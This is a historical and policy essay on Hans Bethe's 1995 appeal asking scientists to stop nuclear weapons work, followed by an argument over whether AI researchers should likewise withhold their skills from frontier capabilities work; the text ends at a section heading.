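# Hans Bethe's 1995 appeal to scientists to stop nuclear weapons work, as a precedent for AI

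## What Bethe asked scientists to do

In July 1995, twelve days before the fiftieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, the physicist Hans Bethe published a one-page letter asking scientists in every country to stop working on further nuclear weapons. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy group founded in 1945 by scientists from the wartime Manhattan Project, circulated it as the "Atomic Scientists' Appeal". Bethe asked individual researchers to refuse this work whatever their governments decided, whereas appeals about nuclear weapons usually ask governments to sign a treaty or dismantle an arsenal. For that reason, people have occasionally cited the letter in debates over other technologies. The computer scientist Bill Joy did so in 2000, in an essay urging researchers to hold back from the most dangerous work in robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology. The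 same argument is now relevant to research into artificial intelligence (AI).

Hans Bethe was born in Strasbourg, trained in Germany and spent most of his career at Cornell University. He won the 1967 Nobel Prize in Physics for explaining how stars produce their energy. According to Physics Today's *Hans in War and Peace*, he turned down invitations to work on the atomic bomb for months because he doubted that anyone could produce enough weapons-grade uranium in time to affect the war, but he changed his mind after seeing Enrico Fermi's work. He then headed the Theoretical Division at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first bombs. He never repudiated that work, and he believed that the bombing had saved Japanese lives by bringing a prompt surrender, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Atomic Scientists Appeal to Colleagues* (1995), the newsletter article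 that reported the appeal. The Nuclear Museum's *Hans Bethe's Interview (1982)* notes that he also had a part in developing the hydrogen bomb, which he had opposed. So he did not write the 1995 letter as a pacifist or to apologise for his work on the bombs used in 1945.

The timing of Bethe's appeal looked favourable. In the early 1990s Washington and Moscow had signed two treaties cutting their long-range arsenals. President George H. W. Bush had also withdrawn most American tactical nuclear weapons in 1991, and Mikhail Gorbachev had reciprocated. The United States had carried out its last test explosion in September 1992. Congress had allowed up to 15 more, and the physicist Frank von Hippel told PBS that White House staff prepared to use all of them in 1993, until Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary put the decision on hold. In the spring of 1995 most of the world's countries agreed to extend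 the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely. Makhijani and Zerriffi (1998) complained in *Dangerous Thermonuclear Quest* that the nuclear powers promised a test ban in return but made no other explicit commitment to disarm. Diplomats were still negotiating that ban when President Jacques Chirac announced in June 1995 that France would resume testing in the South Pacific.

### The letter and its dates

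Bethe's appeal was four short paragraphs long. He began by saying that he had taken part in the Manhattan Project at the most senior level and, at 88, was one of the few such people still alive. Looking back over the half-century since, he felt "the most intense relief" that nobody had used the weapons after the Second World War, and horror that countries had built tens of thousands of them, a hundred times more than anyone at Los Alamos had imagined.

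The third paragraph of *Letter from Nobel Laureate Hans A. Bethe* contains his argument. Bethe approved of the disarmament then under way, but observed that some countries, which he did not name, were still developing nuclear weapons. He thought it uncertain whether governments would ever agree to stop, but wrote that individual scientists could "still influence this process by withholding their skills". He therefore asked scientists everywhere to "cease and desist from work creating, developing, improving and manufacturing" any "further nuclear weapons" and other weapons of potential mass destruction, such as chemical and biological weapons.

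The reasoning is that weapons programmes need people with rare skills, and those people can have some influence over the outcome by refusing to take part, even in years when diplomacy fails. Bethe wrote of influencing the process but did not promise that refusal would end it. He did not estimate how many scientists would have to refuse before a programme slowed down, or discuss whether others would fill the empty posts.

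Jeremy Stone, president of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), released the letter on 25 July 1995 in Hiroshima, with endorsements from other Manhattan Project veterans. He did so at a meeting of Pugwash, the international conferences at which scientists have discussed arms control since 1957. Bethe must have written the letter before 2 July, because he gave his age as 88 and turned 89 that day. It may even predate Chirac's announcement of the French tests, so it may not have been a response to them. FAS reproduced the signed page on the back of its September/October newsletter, and the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* printed the letter in November, so citations to November 1995 refer to the same text. Some quotations cut Bethe's call short. Nuclear Watch New Mexico, citing the *Bulletin*, ends it at nuclear weapons, while the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation has published the sentence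 with the part about chemical and biological weapons included.

### What the call covers

Bethe's four verbs cover work from a theorist's first sketch of a design to an engineer's job on the production line. "Improving" matters most for a country that already has thousands of warheads, since it can gain new military abilities by altering them. In the spring of 1997, the United States began fielding the B61-11, a bomb that penetrates the earth to destroy underground facilities. The government called it a modification of an existing weapon. The disarmament campaigner Greg Mello (1997), in *Shades of Dr. Strangelove*, called it the first new nuclear capability in the American arsenal since 1989. A scientist who accepted Bethe's appeal would not have needed to settle that dispute, because the appeal covers improvement as well as creation. The appeal does refer to "further" weapons, but reading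 that word to exclude changes to old bombs would leave "improving" with almost no meaning, since nobody can improve a weapon that does not yet exist.

The word "further" limits the appeal. Bethe did not ask scientists to stop maintaining or dismantling existing warheads, and both jobs need people who understand weapons. This fits his view that disarmament would be gradual, since someone would have to keep the remaining weapons safe in the meantime. By June 1997, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Specter Haunts Us Still*, he was suggesting that the United States and Russia could each cut their arsenals to as few as 100 weapons, and perhaps one day to none. The START II treaty would have left each country with about 3,000.

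The wording of Bethe's 1995 appeal can be read as either including or excluding remanufacture, in which a plant replaces an ageing warhead with a new copy of the same design. Remanufacture does not enlarge the stockpile or involve a new design, but the plant is still manufacturing a nuclear weapon.

Bethe attached no conditions. He asked scientists to stop whether or not their counterparts abroad had stopped or a treaty had come into force. A physicist in New Mexico could not justify continuing by citing the refusal of a physicist in the Urals, or vice versa. Arms control in that period, by contrast, made each side's cuts depend on the other's and on inspectors to confirm them. Bethe proposed no inspectors and no pledge for scientists to sign. For biological weapons, he was asking researchers to respect a ban that had been in force since 1975, and for chemical weapons, one that governments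 had signed in 1993 but not yet brought into force. Nuclear weapons were the only case in which he asked scientists to go well beyond what their governments had accepted.

### How Bethe read his own line in 1997

In a letter to President Bill Clinton dated 25 April 1997, Bethe specified how early in the process of invention he wanted work to stop. FAS released the letter on 15 May, and Disarmament Diplomacy's *Prominent Physicist Urges US Ban on New Nuclear Weapons* (1997) printed long extracts. Bethe wanted the United States to declare that it was not working in any way on further weapons of mass destruction. He quoted the 1995 call and said that the president and the laboratories' directors and scientists should all adopt it.

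Bethe wanted to end all physical experiments whose "primary purpose" was to design new types of nuclear weapons, however small the explosion. Experiments aimed at peaceful uses of nuclear energy could continue. He went further and opposed funding computer experiments, "or even creative thought", directed at new categories of weapon. The government could refuse to pay for such thinking, though it could not prevent it. Stone described the letter as a reverse replay of Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt about the possibility of an atomic weapon.

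Bethe's example was meant to be the pure-fusion weapon. (The printed extracts have "pure-fission", which must be a slip, because the bombs of 1945 were fission weapons and Bethe was describing a new type that would probably never work.) In an ordinary hydrogen bomb, a fission explosion supplies the heat and pressure that make light nuclei fuse. A pure-fusion weapon would have no fission stage, so it could be very small and would need no plutonium or highly enriched uranium, the materials whose scarcity is the main barrier to building a bomb. Makhijani and Zerriffi estimated that the neutrons from a device with the force of one ton of TNT would kill over an area about a hundred times larger than a conventional explosive with the same blast effect would. In 1998 nobody had shown that such a weapon was feasible.

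Bethe appealed to Clinton on grounds of national interest. The United States already had a very wide range of weapon designs and needed no more. Its laboratories were by far the most likely to invent new types, which would in time spread to other countries and threaten the United States, so the country in the lead should not pioneer them. This reverses the usual worry that restraint hands the lead to a rival. The argument is strongest where the leader is well ahead and its inventions are easy to copy. Bethe thought that even a failed attempt would do harm, because reports that American scientists were trying to invent such weapons would damage the campaign for disarmament. If they succeeded, terrorists might one day have a new kind of weapon available to them.

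The 1997 letter is less absolute than its most quoted phrase. Bethe wrote sometimes of "new designs" and sometimes of "new types" or "categories". "New designs" is a much broader class, since a laboratory can redesign a warhead without creating a new kind of weapon. His actual request was that Clinton make sure no design work was going on that the president "would not certify as absolutely required". This allowed for exceptions, but only the president could make them. According to the headline of Physics Today's *Bethe to Clinton* (1997), Bethe called for a halt to all nuclear weapons research. That overstates the letter, because he fully supported one large part of that research.

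That part was stockpile stewardship, the work of keeping existing nuclear warheads safe and working without explosive tests. Clinton had ordered the American programme in 1993. Physics Today's *Without Explosions to Test the Aging Nuclear Arsenal* reported that, with tests over, the weapons laboratories turned to supercomputers and to inertial fusion, in which lasers or other devices crush a tiny pellet of fuel until its nuclei fuse. Bethe called stewardship a challenging task that he fully supported, but he denied that it required any creative work or experiments on new types of weapon. He saw no need for the laboratories even to stay able to design and certify new warheads, and he added that if the government required this of them, it would still not justify research into new types.

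The stewardship programme Bethe endorsed included some of the work he wanted to end, because the Department of Energy, which runs the laboratories, defined stewardship more broadly than he did. In its 1996 plan for the programme, which Makhijani and Zerriffi quote, the department proposed to preserve its staff's skills by "exercising the process of design of nuclear weapons". The laboratories would build prototypes of two replacement warheads and test them in flight, leaving final development for a later decision. In August 1997, according to the Arms Control Association's *Report Criticizes Stockpile Stewardship Program* (1997), the Natural Resources Defense Council accused the department of seeking the ability to design advanced new weapons without testing them; the department defended its plan. *The Stockpile Stewardship Charade*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, proposed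 defining stewardship more narrowly, as curatorship of the existing stockpile with limited remanufacture to fix any problems. Bethe's letter is closer to that definition than to the department's.

His test of primary purpose has a weakness here. A fusion laser built to study old warheads passes it, even if the results would also help someone design a new one. Makhijani and Zerriffi preferred a rule based on what the machine does, regardless of its purpose. They would have banned any experiment that ignites fusion fuel in an explosion and capped the output of the rest at 100 trillion neutrons a shot. An inspector can measure neutron output more easily than intentions. But the rule would have halted the National Ignition Facility, the giant laser then under construction at the Livermore laboratory in California, which the department regarded as a central tool of stewardship. Makhijani and Zerriffi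 answered that stewardship could do without the laser, at least for safety, because fusion in a warhead begins only after the fission stage has detonated, when the accident would already have happened.

Bethe had suggested that Clinton make a public statement against new kinds of nuclear weapon during the Senate's hearings on the test ban, partly "to discipline the bureaucracy". Over the following year, Clinton publicly linked the ban to the stewardship programme. On 22 September 1997 he asked the Senate to consent to ratification (Clinton, 1997, *Letter From President Clinton Transmitting CTBT to Senate*). In a speech early in 1998, reproduced by the Acronym Institute, he argued that the country still needed an arsenal strong enough to deter any adversary, and he presented stewardship as the way to maintain it. Bethe kept lobbying for the treaty, and in 1999 he joined the physicists Freeman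 Dyson and Herbert York in a letter urging the Senate to ratify it (Physics World, *Physicists call on Senate to ratify treaty*). The Senate rejected the treaty that October.

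## How scientists and weapons laboratories responded

The Federation of American Scientists (FAS), which sponsored Bethe's appeal, gathered endorsements for it before its launch in Hiroshima, and Pugwash added its own within days. Nearly everything known about this support comes from FAS's own newsletter, so the account is probably a generous one. The FAS Council endorsed the letter, the first time in the organisation's 50 years that it had called on scientists to stop working on further nuclear weapons. FAS then collected signatures from most of its surviving members from the Manhattan Project era, including Marvin Goldberger, Jerome Karle, Glenn Seaborg, Philip Morrison, Victor Weisskopf, Robert Wilson and Herbert York. Richard Garwin, who had helped develop the hydrogen bomb, also signed.

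The signers knew the work they were asking others to give up. York, for instance, had been the founding director of Livermore. But all of them were past 65, and few if any still had a weapons job to leave. FAS, an arms control organisation, also drew most of the names from its own membership. The list shows that eminent veterans agreed with Bethe, but it is weak evidence of what physicists then working at the laboratories thought.

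In Hiroshima, Jeremy Stone persuaded all but one of the Pugwash Council members present to support Bethe's letter. FAS did not name the holdout. The Council's final statement endorsed the letter and called it "a remarkable document." Pugwash had never issued a similar appeal, although one of its senior officials admitted that the idea had come up before.

According to FAS, several observers remarked that scientists find it much easier to call on governments than on colleagues, because an appeal to colleagues implies censure of those who disagree. This may explain why Pugwash had held back. A weapons designer and a lifelong critic of the bomb can both sign a letter asking the president for a treaty. But if the critic asks designers to stop work, the critic implicitly accuses those who continue of doing wrong, and they may include friends or former students. Pugwash had a particular reason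 to avoid this, because its meetings depended on the willingness of scientists who advised their governments to attend.

Some people welcomed the appeal for this reason. One scientist called it a "breath of fresh air", and many saw it as a precedent for related efforts. The appeal was also a mild form of censure, since Bethe criticised a type of work and named nobody. A year earlier, the Federation of American Scientists (1994) had been much harsher about Edward Teller, the physicist most closely associated with the hydrogen bomb, calling his behavior throughout the arms race "reprehensible".

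### The quarrel in Hiroshima

Joseph Rotblat, the president of Pugwash, was a Polish-born physicist who had gone to Los Alamos because he feared that Germany would build the bomb first. He resigned on grounds of conscience when intelligence showed that the Germans had made minimal progress (Milne and Hinde, 2005, *Joseph Rotblat 1908-2005*). He was the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds (Gronlund, 2023, *Physicists Built the Bomb, Urged Restraint Too*). According to lecture slides from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste, he first had to disprove an accusation of spying for the Soviet Union, and he could go only after promising not to tell other Los Alamos physicists why. The project therefore lost one physicist, and his resignation could not persuade others to follow, whereas Bethe's appeal was public from the start.

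On the opening day of the conference, Rotblat gave an illustrated lecture on American culpability for Hiroshima. He apologised to the Japanese people as a scientist and said that building the bombs had been "unnecessary" and using them "unjustified". He believed that Japan had been close to surrender and that the real purpose of the bombing was to impress the Russians. Stone objected from the audience, although he knew that a row could overshadow the appeal. He criticised Rotblat for not scheduling an alternative view and said that most scholars, and most of the "scientists of conscience" within FAS, rejected this version of history. Bethe thought that the bombing had saved lives. A few days later, the historian Barton Bernstein presented the majority view at another session.

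Japanese reporters took Stone's intervention to mean that FAS was hawkish, but they received the appeal favorably the next day. The main Hiroshima newspaper printed small pictures of Bethe, Morrison, Seaborg and York. Another paper made up a quotation calling the appeal "part of a drive for zero nuclear weapons". FAS was grateful for the help, though Bethe's letter had not set zero nuclear weapons as a goal.

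Rotblat and Bethe could support the same refusal because the letter did not require agreement about the past. Rotblat thought work on the bomb should have ended once Germany was no longer a competitor, while Bethe thought finishing and using it had been right. Neither saw a reason to develop more weapons in 1995. A designer who had spent the Cold War at Livermore could likewise stop without conceding that those decades had been a mistake. This made the appeal easier to join and its censure less harsh.

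Rotblat became the appeal's most prominent advocate. He and Pugwash shared the Nobel Peace Prize that year, and his December lecture, *Nobel Peace Prize Acceptance Speech* (Rotblat, 1995), quoted Bethe's statement in full. He said that if all scientists heeded it, there would be no new nuclear warheads, no new chemical and biological poisons, and no French scientists at Mururoa, the Pacific atoll where France was then testing, and "the arms race would be truly over." This is almost true by definition because it assumes that everyone complies. Rotblat did not say what would follow if only some did.

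In his lecture, Rotblat gave a reason, missing from Bethe's letter, to think that scientists had unusual power over the arms race. He quoted Lord Zuckerman, a longtime chief scientific adviser to the British government, who wrote that new warheads begin with a proposal from "the man in the laboratory" and that the military commander is not central to the process. If Zuckerman was right, scientists who refused to work on weapons would deprive governments of ideas for them as well as the labour to build them. Rotblat also wanted scientists to expose concealed research and perhaps to take a voluntary oath. He warned that those who spoke out might suffer greatly, as Mordechai Vanunu had for revealing Israel's nuclear secrets.

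Five years later, Rotblat was puzzled that the appeal had caused so little discussion. In *Bomb parents wonder what they did wrong*, a review of two new books centred on Bethe, Rotblat (2000) observed that both quoted the 1995 statement "with hardly a comment". He considered it the first call by a scientist of Bethe's stature for a boycott of nuclear weapons work, and thought that the boycott, if heeded, would have ended the American stockpile stewardship programme. Since Bethe seemed to support parts of that programme, Rotblat wondered whether he was "finally succumbing to doubts and internal contradictions". Bethe's distinction between maintaining old warheads and developing further ones resolves much of the apparent contradiction. Still, if Rotblat, the appeal's strongest supporter, could misjudge where Bethe drew the line, a physicist at Los Alamos could easily have done the same.

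### Inside the laboratories

There appears to be no record of a reply to the appeal by Los Alamos, Livermore, or the weapons laboratories of Russia, Britain, France or China. No documented case exists of a scientist resigning or turning down weapons work because of it.

Los Alamos continued to honour Bethe. The biography on Los Alamos National Laboratory's website, *Hans A. Bethe*, credits him with a legacy of "genius and conscience" and says that he built atomic weapons and "called for a halt to their proliferation". Proliferation usually means the spread of weapons to more countries. Bethe's request was less comfortable for Los Alamos, because he had asked its own staff to stop developing them.

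Officials in Washington were meanwhile working to keep weapons scientists interested in their jobs. The architect of stockpile stewardship recalled in a Los Alamos National Laboratory magazine that he wanted the laboratories to maintain old weapons instead of designing new ones, as Bethe did. But the programme was built around a hard scientific problem, and its architect said the laboratories "couldn't help themselves because that's what scientists love to do". The appeal of this work, along with a good salary, made it harder to persuade physicists to withdraw their skills.

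The closest response to Bethe's appeal was the resignation of two Livermore employees in protest, though neither is known to have acted because of him. Andreas Toupadakis, a chemist, joined the laboratory in 1998 to do environmental work but was assigned to nuclear weapons. *Two Whistleblowers Quit Lab* (Kelley, 2000) reports that he told a public hearing he had refused, and that within a week he was in a cubicle one floor down. He resigned at the end of January 2000. In an open letter, quoted in Concerned Citizens for Nuclear Safety's *Scientist quits Lawrence Livermore Lab and Condemns Nuclear Weapons*, he asked everyone from custodians to engineers "to withhold their skills from weapons work".

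That phrase is very close to Bethe's "withholding their skills", and Toupadakis may have borrowed it. But the authority he is known to have cited is the 1955 manifesto by Albert Einstein and Bertrand Russell, according to the Institute for Public Accuracy's *Scientist's Resignation Raises Questions About Nuclear Policy*. He also went further than Bethe by objecting to maintaining weapons as well as developing them. He gave up a permanent job paying $91,000 a year for part-time teaching without health insurance. Anti-nuclear campaigners called his departure rare and perhaps unprecedented for a weapons scientist in mid-career. If they were right, Bethe's appeal had prompted no public resignation of this kind in the United States in its first four and a half years.

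Isaac Trotts, a 25-year-old programmer, left Livermore in March 2001 after five months. In an open letter printed in Disarmament Diplomacy's *Lawrence Livermore Lab Scientist Quits over Weapons Work* (2001), he explained that he had understood stewardship to mean keeping warheads safe, but then discovered that the supercomputing programme he worked for had helped to give the B61 bomb its ability to penetrate the earth. A laboratory spokesman replied that Livermore had stopped designing and developing weapons in 1992. He told Perlman (2001), in *Engineer Quits, Blasts Livermore Lab*, that modifications had openly been part of stewardship since 1993 and did not alter a warhead's nuclear components. Another newspaper quoted a spokesman as saying "new capabilities are part of weapons modifications". This was a fair defence against the charge of secretly designing new warheads, but Bethe had also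 asked scientists to stop improving weapons.

Two resignations are very few compared with the tens of thousands of scientists and engineers that the Los Alamos Study Group's *Pledge to Renounce Weapons of Mass Destruction*, part of a 2001 campaign for refusal, counted as working on American nuclear weapon systems. Some of those who stayed silent may have agreed with Bethe, because employees had reason to be careful. In 1998 the Labor Department found that Livermore had retaliated against David Lappa, an engineer who refused to sign a report on safety violations in its plutonium facility. Los Alamos dismissed the political scientist James Doyle after he published an article debating the value of possessing nuclear weapons, according to Physics Today's *Ernest Moniz asked to intervene in firing* (2014). FAS believed that the article was the reason. Others may have quietly moved to different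 fields or never applied, and nobody seems to have tried to count them.

### Weapons work since 1995

Nuclear testing continued after the appeal. France began a new series of tests in September 1995, six weeks after the appeal's launch in Hiroshima, and finished in January 1996. China carried out its last test in July 1996. India and Pakistan tested in May 1998, and North Korea did so six times between 2006 and 2017. When Pugwash returned to Hiroshima for the sixtieth anniversary, its Council described the decade since it had endorsed Bethe's letter as one of "missed opportunities", in which more states had acquired nuclear weapons and disarmament had made little tangible progress (Pugwash, 2005).

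The established nuclear powers largely stopped explosive testing, but probably not because of Bethe's appeal. The last American test was in 1992, nearly three years before he wrote, and Livermore says its design work ended the same year. With the Cold War over, the United States and Russia were already each dismantling about 2,000 warheads a year, according to Rotblat.

On 11 August 1995, 17 days after Stone released the letter, President Clinton announced that he would seek a test ban with no allowance for even small nuclear explosions. Although the timing suggests a link to the appeal, Clinton (1995), in *Public Papers of the Presidents of the United States*, said later that year that he could make the decision because the energy secretary and the directors of the weapons laboratories had assured him they could maintain the arsenal. Gronlund also gives much of the credit for Clinton's signing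 of the ban in 1996 to JASON, a group of senior scientists who advise the American government. JASON found no technical reason to stay out of a permanent ban, provided a country could withdraw if its supreme national interest required a test.

Clinton's explanation shows that the test ban depended politically on weapons scientists promising to stay in their jobs. If they had all refused weapons work in August 1995, the directors could not have given their assurances, and Clinton might not have backed the ban. Bethe avoided this problem by leaving maintenance out of his appeal, but Toupadakis's broader version would have faced it.

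Increased funding also worked against the appeal. A week after signing the test ban treaty, Clinton authorised what Physics Today called "a huge increase in funds" for testing weapons without exploding them. Physics Today's *The big science of stockpile stewardship* describes plutonium experiments that continued in Nevada, kept below the point at which a nuclear explosion begins. The laboratories therefore had more to offer young physicists after the ban than the treaty alone would suggest.

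Bethe had thought that scientists could exert influence while governments hesitated, but his sponsor, FAS, soon sounded less confident. Less than two years after launching the appeal, the Federation of American Scientists (1997) welcomed a statement by retired generals in favour of deep cuts. It wrote that pressure from scientists and the public would never be enough to make governments give up such weapons, and that military officers had to call for it first.

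The United States has since returned to making and designing warheads. In 2025 it completed the first B61-13, a new version of the bomb that troubled Trotts, and it is developing the W93 for submarine-launched missiles. China had built up about 600 warheads by that year. Late in 2025 President Donald Trump suggested that the United States might resume explosive testing after a pause of more than three decades. The suggestion caused worldwide anxiety, according to Briefly's *Scientists Say Public Engagement and Pressure Are Key to Reducing Nuclear Risks*.

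Most organised protest still targets governments. The Arms Control Association's *A New Call to Halt and Reverse the Nuclear Arms Race* (2025) urged Washington to negotiate with Russia and the other nuclear powers, and invited former officials, cultural figures and civil society leaders to sign. But some people still appeal to individual scientists, as Bethe did. In April 2026, Prager and Córdova Carrizales asked in *Does nuclear stockpile stewardship's science diminish global security?* whether the research that replaced nuclear testing makes the world less safe. They addressed the question especially to scientists choosing what to work on.

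## The case for AI researchers following Bethe's example

Less than five years after Bethe published his appeal, Bill Joy, a cofounder and the chief scientist of the computer maker Sun Microsystems, applied it to technologies that companies were developing for commercial use. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an essay for Wired, Joy (2000) argued that genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics could drive humanity to extinction. He included in robotics machines more intelligent than people, which he thought might exist by 2030. He had never felt that he was designing an intelligent machine, but he now suspected that his tools would help others build "the technology that may replace our species".

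Nuclear weapons had been hard to make because a country needed scarce materials, closely guarded information and large plants. Joy thought that knowledge alone would be enough to misuse the new technologies, so a small group or even one person could cause a catastrophe. He also wrote that products such as robots might copy themselves, whereas a bomb explodes only once.

Joy considered defences first and found none that he trusted. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed a nanotechnological shield, a kind of immune system for the biosphere, but Joy replied that it might attack the biosphere itself. He thought genetic engineering and robotics were too powerful for anyone to build a shield against them in time, and that developing one would be at least as dangerous as the threat. The only alternative he saw was relinquishment, by which he meant not developing the most dangerous technologies and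 not pursuing some kinds of knowledge.

Joy's precedent was the United States' decision to give up biological weapons unilaterally and without preconditions. Such weapons take enormous effort to create but are easy for others to copy, so the country was safer if it did not pioneer them. Bethe had made the same argument about new types of nuclear weapon in a 1997 letter to President Clinton, which Joy cited in a note.

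Joy expected relinquishment to be harder to verify than a nuclear treaty. Inspectors can detect the radioactivity from a nuclear test, and they can mostly tell a power programme from a weapons programme. The new technologies had no such clear division between commercial and military uses. Inspectors would have to examine companies' computers as well as their buildings, and the companies would want to protect their trade secrets. Joy therefore thought verification also needed the cooperation of the scientists and engineers doing the work. He argued that they should adopt a strong ethical code, similar to the Hippocratic oath, and be willing to blow the whistle "even at high personal cost". He wrote that this would answer Bethe's call.

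Joy wanted society to decide what to relinquish and scientists to then help enforce that decision, whereas Bethe wanted scientists to act without waiting for one. The oath and whistleblowing Joy proposed are closer to Joseph Rotblat's Nobel lecture than to Bethe's letter. But Joy also accepted a personal duty that did not depend on any agreement. He worked on making software more reliable, and he wrote that he would be "morally obligated to stop this work" if he came to believe it made the world more dangerous, which he could imagine happening.

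### What AI researchers would refuse to do

Bethe's appeal asked scientists to stop work on "further nuclear weapons", but Joy's quotation of it in Wired leaves out "further". Without that word, the appeal seems to forbid remanufacturing old warheads, which the original did not rule out, so readers who know the appeal only from Wired will think Bethe asked for more than he did.

The missing word "further" is useful when the appeal is applied to AI. Researchers who refuse to build further systems stop capabilities work, the research that makes AI more powerful, but can still study and secure existing systems. Without that word, refusal seems to mean leaving the field altogether, including efforts to make AI safe.

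Bethe's request does not cover most AI research, even on Joy's reading. It concerned weapons, and a company training a general-purpose model is not making a weapon, even if somebody could later use the model to design a pathogen. Joy connected the two by grouping "knowledge-enabled mass destruction" with weapons of mass destruction. An AI researcher who follows Bethe today is therefore extending his reasoning to a case he did not mention.

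Capabilities work is also difficult to separate from safety work. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Michael Nielsen (2023) argued that most practical work on alignment, which tries to make AI systems behave as people intend, is also capabilities work. His main example was a technique that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, which Paul Christiano, a pioneer of AI safety, helped to develop. The technique made ChatGPT polite enough to become hugely popular, and that popularity drew more money into the race to build stronger systems. Nielsen thought anyone who takes the danger seriously faces a dilemma, because alignment work may be humanity's only chance of building safe systems but also brings dangerous ones closer. He could not resolve the dilemma at the time.

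In *ASI existential risk*, Nielsen (2025) advised people to work on governance, on defences outside the AI companies, or on a pause, and said this mostly did not include alignment work. He feared that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had made human extinction or a similar disaster more likely. He suggested that researchers ask whether their work makes the AI companies more powerful or builds capacity elsewhere in society.

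Stockpile stewardship had blurred Bethe's line between maintenance and development in much the same way. If Nielsen is right, a refusal that exempts safety research would not address part of the problem. But if the refusal included safety research, people would have to give up much more, and fewer of them would be working to control existing systems.

In his essay, Nielsen made a demand similar to Bethe's. He argued that everyone working towards AI as capable as people has a moral obligation to investigate the risk seriously and act on what they find, even against their own short-term interests. He drew several examples from nuclear history but did not mention Bethe. Joy's essay is the only known writing that explicitly connects Bethe's appeal to AI.

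### Scarce skills

The case for refusal in AI is strongest if the companies building the most advanced systems depend on rare skills, as Bethe thought weapons programmes did. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) found that technical expertise in advanced AI was still concentrated in a handful of companies, and that the government was "playing catch-up". CNAS was concerned about the government's ability to manage AI risks, but this concentration would help a campaign of refusal. Campaigners would have only a few workplaces to reach, and a company that lost a group of senior researchers would have few places to find equally experienced replacements.

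Nielsen thinks the first superintelligent system, one far better than people at nearly every intellectual task, will probably be extremely expensive and require enormous expertise, although cheaper versions are likely to follow. Joy, by contrast, expected that individuals could use the technologies he feared without large facilities. If Nielsen is right, the first builders will depend on large teams of specialists, as the Manhattan Project did. Those specialists' refusal to take part would have the most effect before the methods become cheap and widely known.

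Researchers' labour may also not stay this valuable for long. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", stating that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research (reprinted in the blogger thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). A company that can assign research to its own AI systems is less vulnerable to resignations. Nuclear weapons designers never faced this problem, because a warhead cannot help design the next one. Researchers who accept the rest of the argument therefore have a reason to refuse soon, while the companies still need them.

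### Acting before governments do

The second part of the case is that scientists can act without waiting for a treaty. Computing has an example from long before Bethe's letter. After the bombing of Hiroshima, a researcher at an aircraft company asked the mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, for a copy of one of his papers. Wiener refused to help anyone who would use his work for military purposes and published his reply in the Atlantic Monthly. He admitted that the researcher could find the paper elsewhere with enough effort, but he welcomed the chance to raise the moral question in public.

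A more recent case involves biologists who had been working towards mirror bacteria, organisms built from mirror images of the molecules in normal life. Immune systems might fail to recognise such bacteria. Nielsen says many of these scientists published a warning in Science in 2024 and publicly abandoned the work. He notes that curiosity had driven their research, so they probably had less money at stake than AI researchers do. Still, they had the skills to continue and chose to stop, as Bethe had wanted weapons scientists to do.

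AI researchers have made a similar promise about one kind of weapon. The Future of Life Institute's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Pledge* calls on governments to pass laws against weapons that choose and kill their targets without a human decision. Because such laws do not yet exist, the signers promise to "neither participate in nor support the development, manufacture, trade, or use" of these weapons. Their reasoning is the same as Bethe's, though they are binding themselves, while Bethe was mostly asking other people to give something up.

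The Future of Life Institute (2018), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, launched the pledge in Stockholm in July 2018 with 2,400 individual signers and more than 160 companies and organisations. Signers included Google DeepMind, its head Demis Hassabis, and the prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The list in the institute's *FLI Open Letters* has since grown to 5,218. The pledge shows that many people in AI accept that they should refuse some kinds of work. But signing required little sacrifice from anyone who had no plans to build weapons, and signers remain free to train the world's most powerful general-purpose model.

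The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to let the military use its technology for domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Nearly a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI then signed a 2026 open letter, "We Will Not Be Divided", urging their employers to resist pressure to loosen similar restrictions, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter urging limits*. These employees wanted their companies to refuse, whereas Bethe appealed to individual scientists, who can stop work without persuading a board of directors.

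The largest recent appeals about advanced AI are directed at governments. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a short statement against the development of superintelligence (SiliconANGLE, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio sign statement urging suspension of AGI development*, 2025). Its first signers included five Nobel laureates, the broadcaster Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser (Hardin, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, 2026). More than 50,000 people signed, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. Such a broad coalition may impress politicians, but most of its members don't do AI research, so they can't follow Bethe's example by stopping.

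The signers of "Pacing the Frontier" do have that power. They included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, according to Fortune (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in The Standard's *Tech employees call for US backed global effort to manage risks*. They did not ask for a pause, and none of them promised to stop work. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they argued that no company or country can slow things down alone.

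Bethe had a similar doubt about governments but concluded that individuals should act anyway. "Pacing the Frontier" argued that governments should prepare to act together because nobody could succeed alone. The Federation of American Scientists had noticed in 1995 that governments are easier to petition than colleagues. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, but they would be very unlikely to have endorsed a call for researchers to walk out.

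Yet even this mild request made some employees cautious. A copy of the launch-day list by akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, contains 1,134 signatures, 267 of them anonymous. Supporters of refusal can still find the list encouraging, because it shows that a large group inside the companies already shares the concern. Those employees could strengthen their petition by saying what work they would stop if governments failed to act.

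Others have looked to Pugwash, the nuclear scientists' conference, as a model. A 2024 commentary in Fortune called for a "Pugwash Conference for AI scientists", with no more than two dozen members drawn from all the leading countries. They would agree on safeguards for companies to adopt voluntarily, and governments would enforce them only if necessary. Joy had wanted something similar in 2000 and regretted that Pugwash had started about 15 years too late. Such a conference could help scientists in rival countries agree on what to refuse, but they could also attend and then return to the same work.

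### Resignation as a warning
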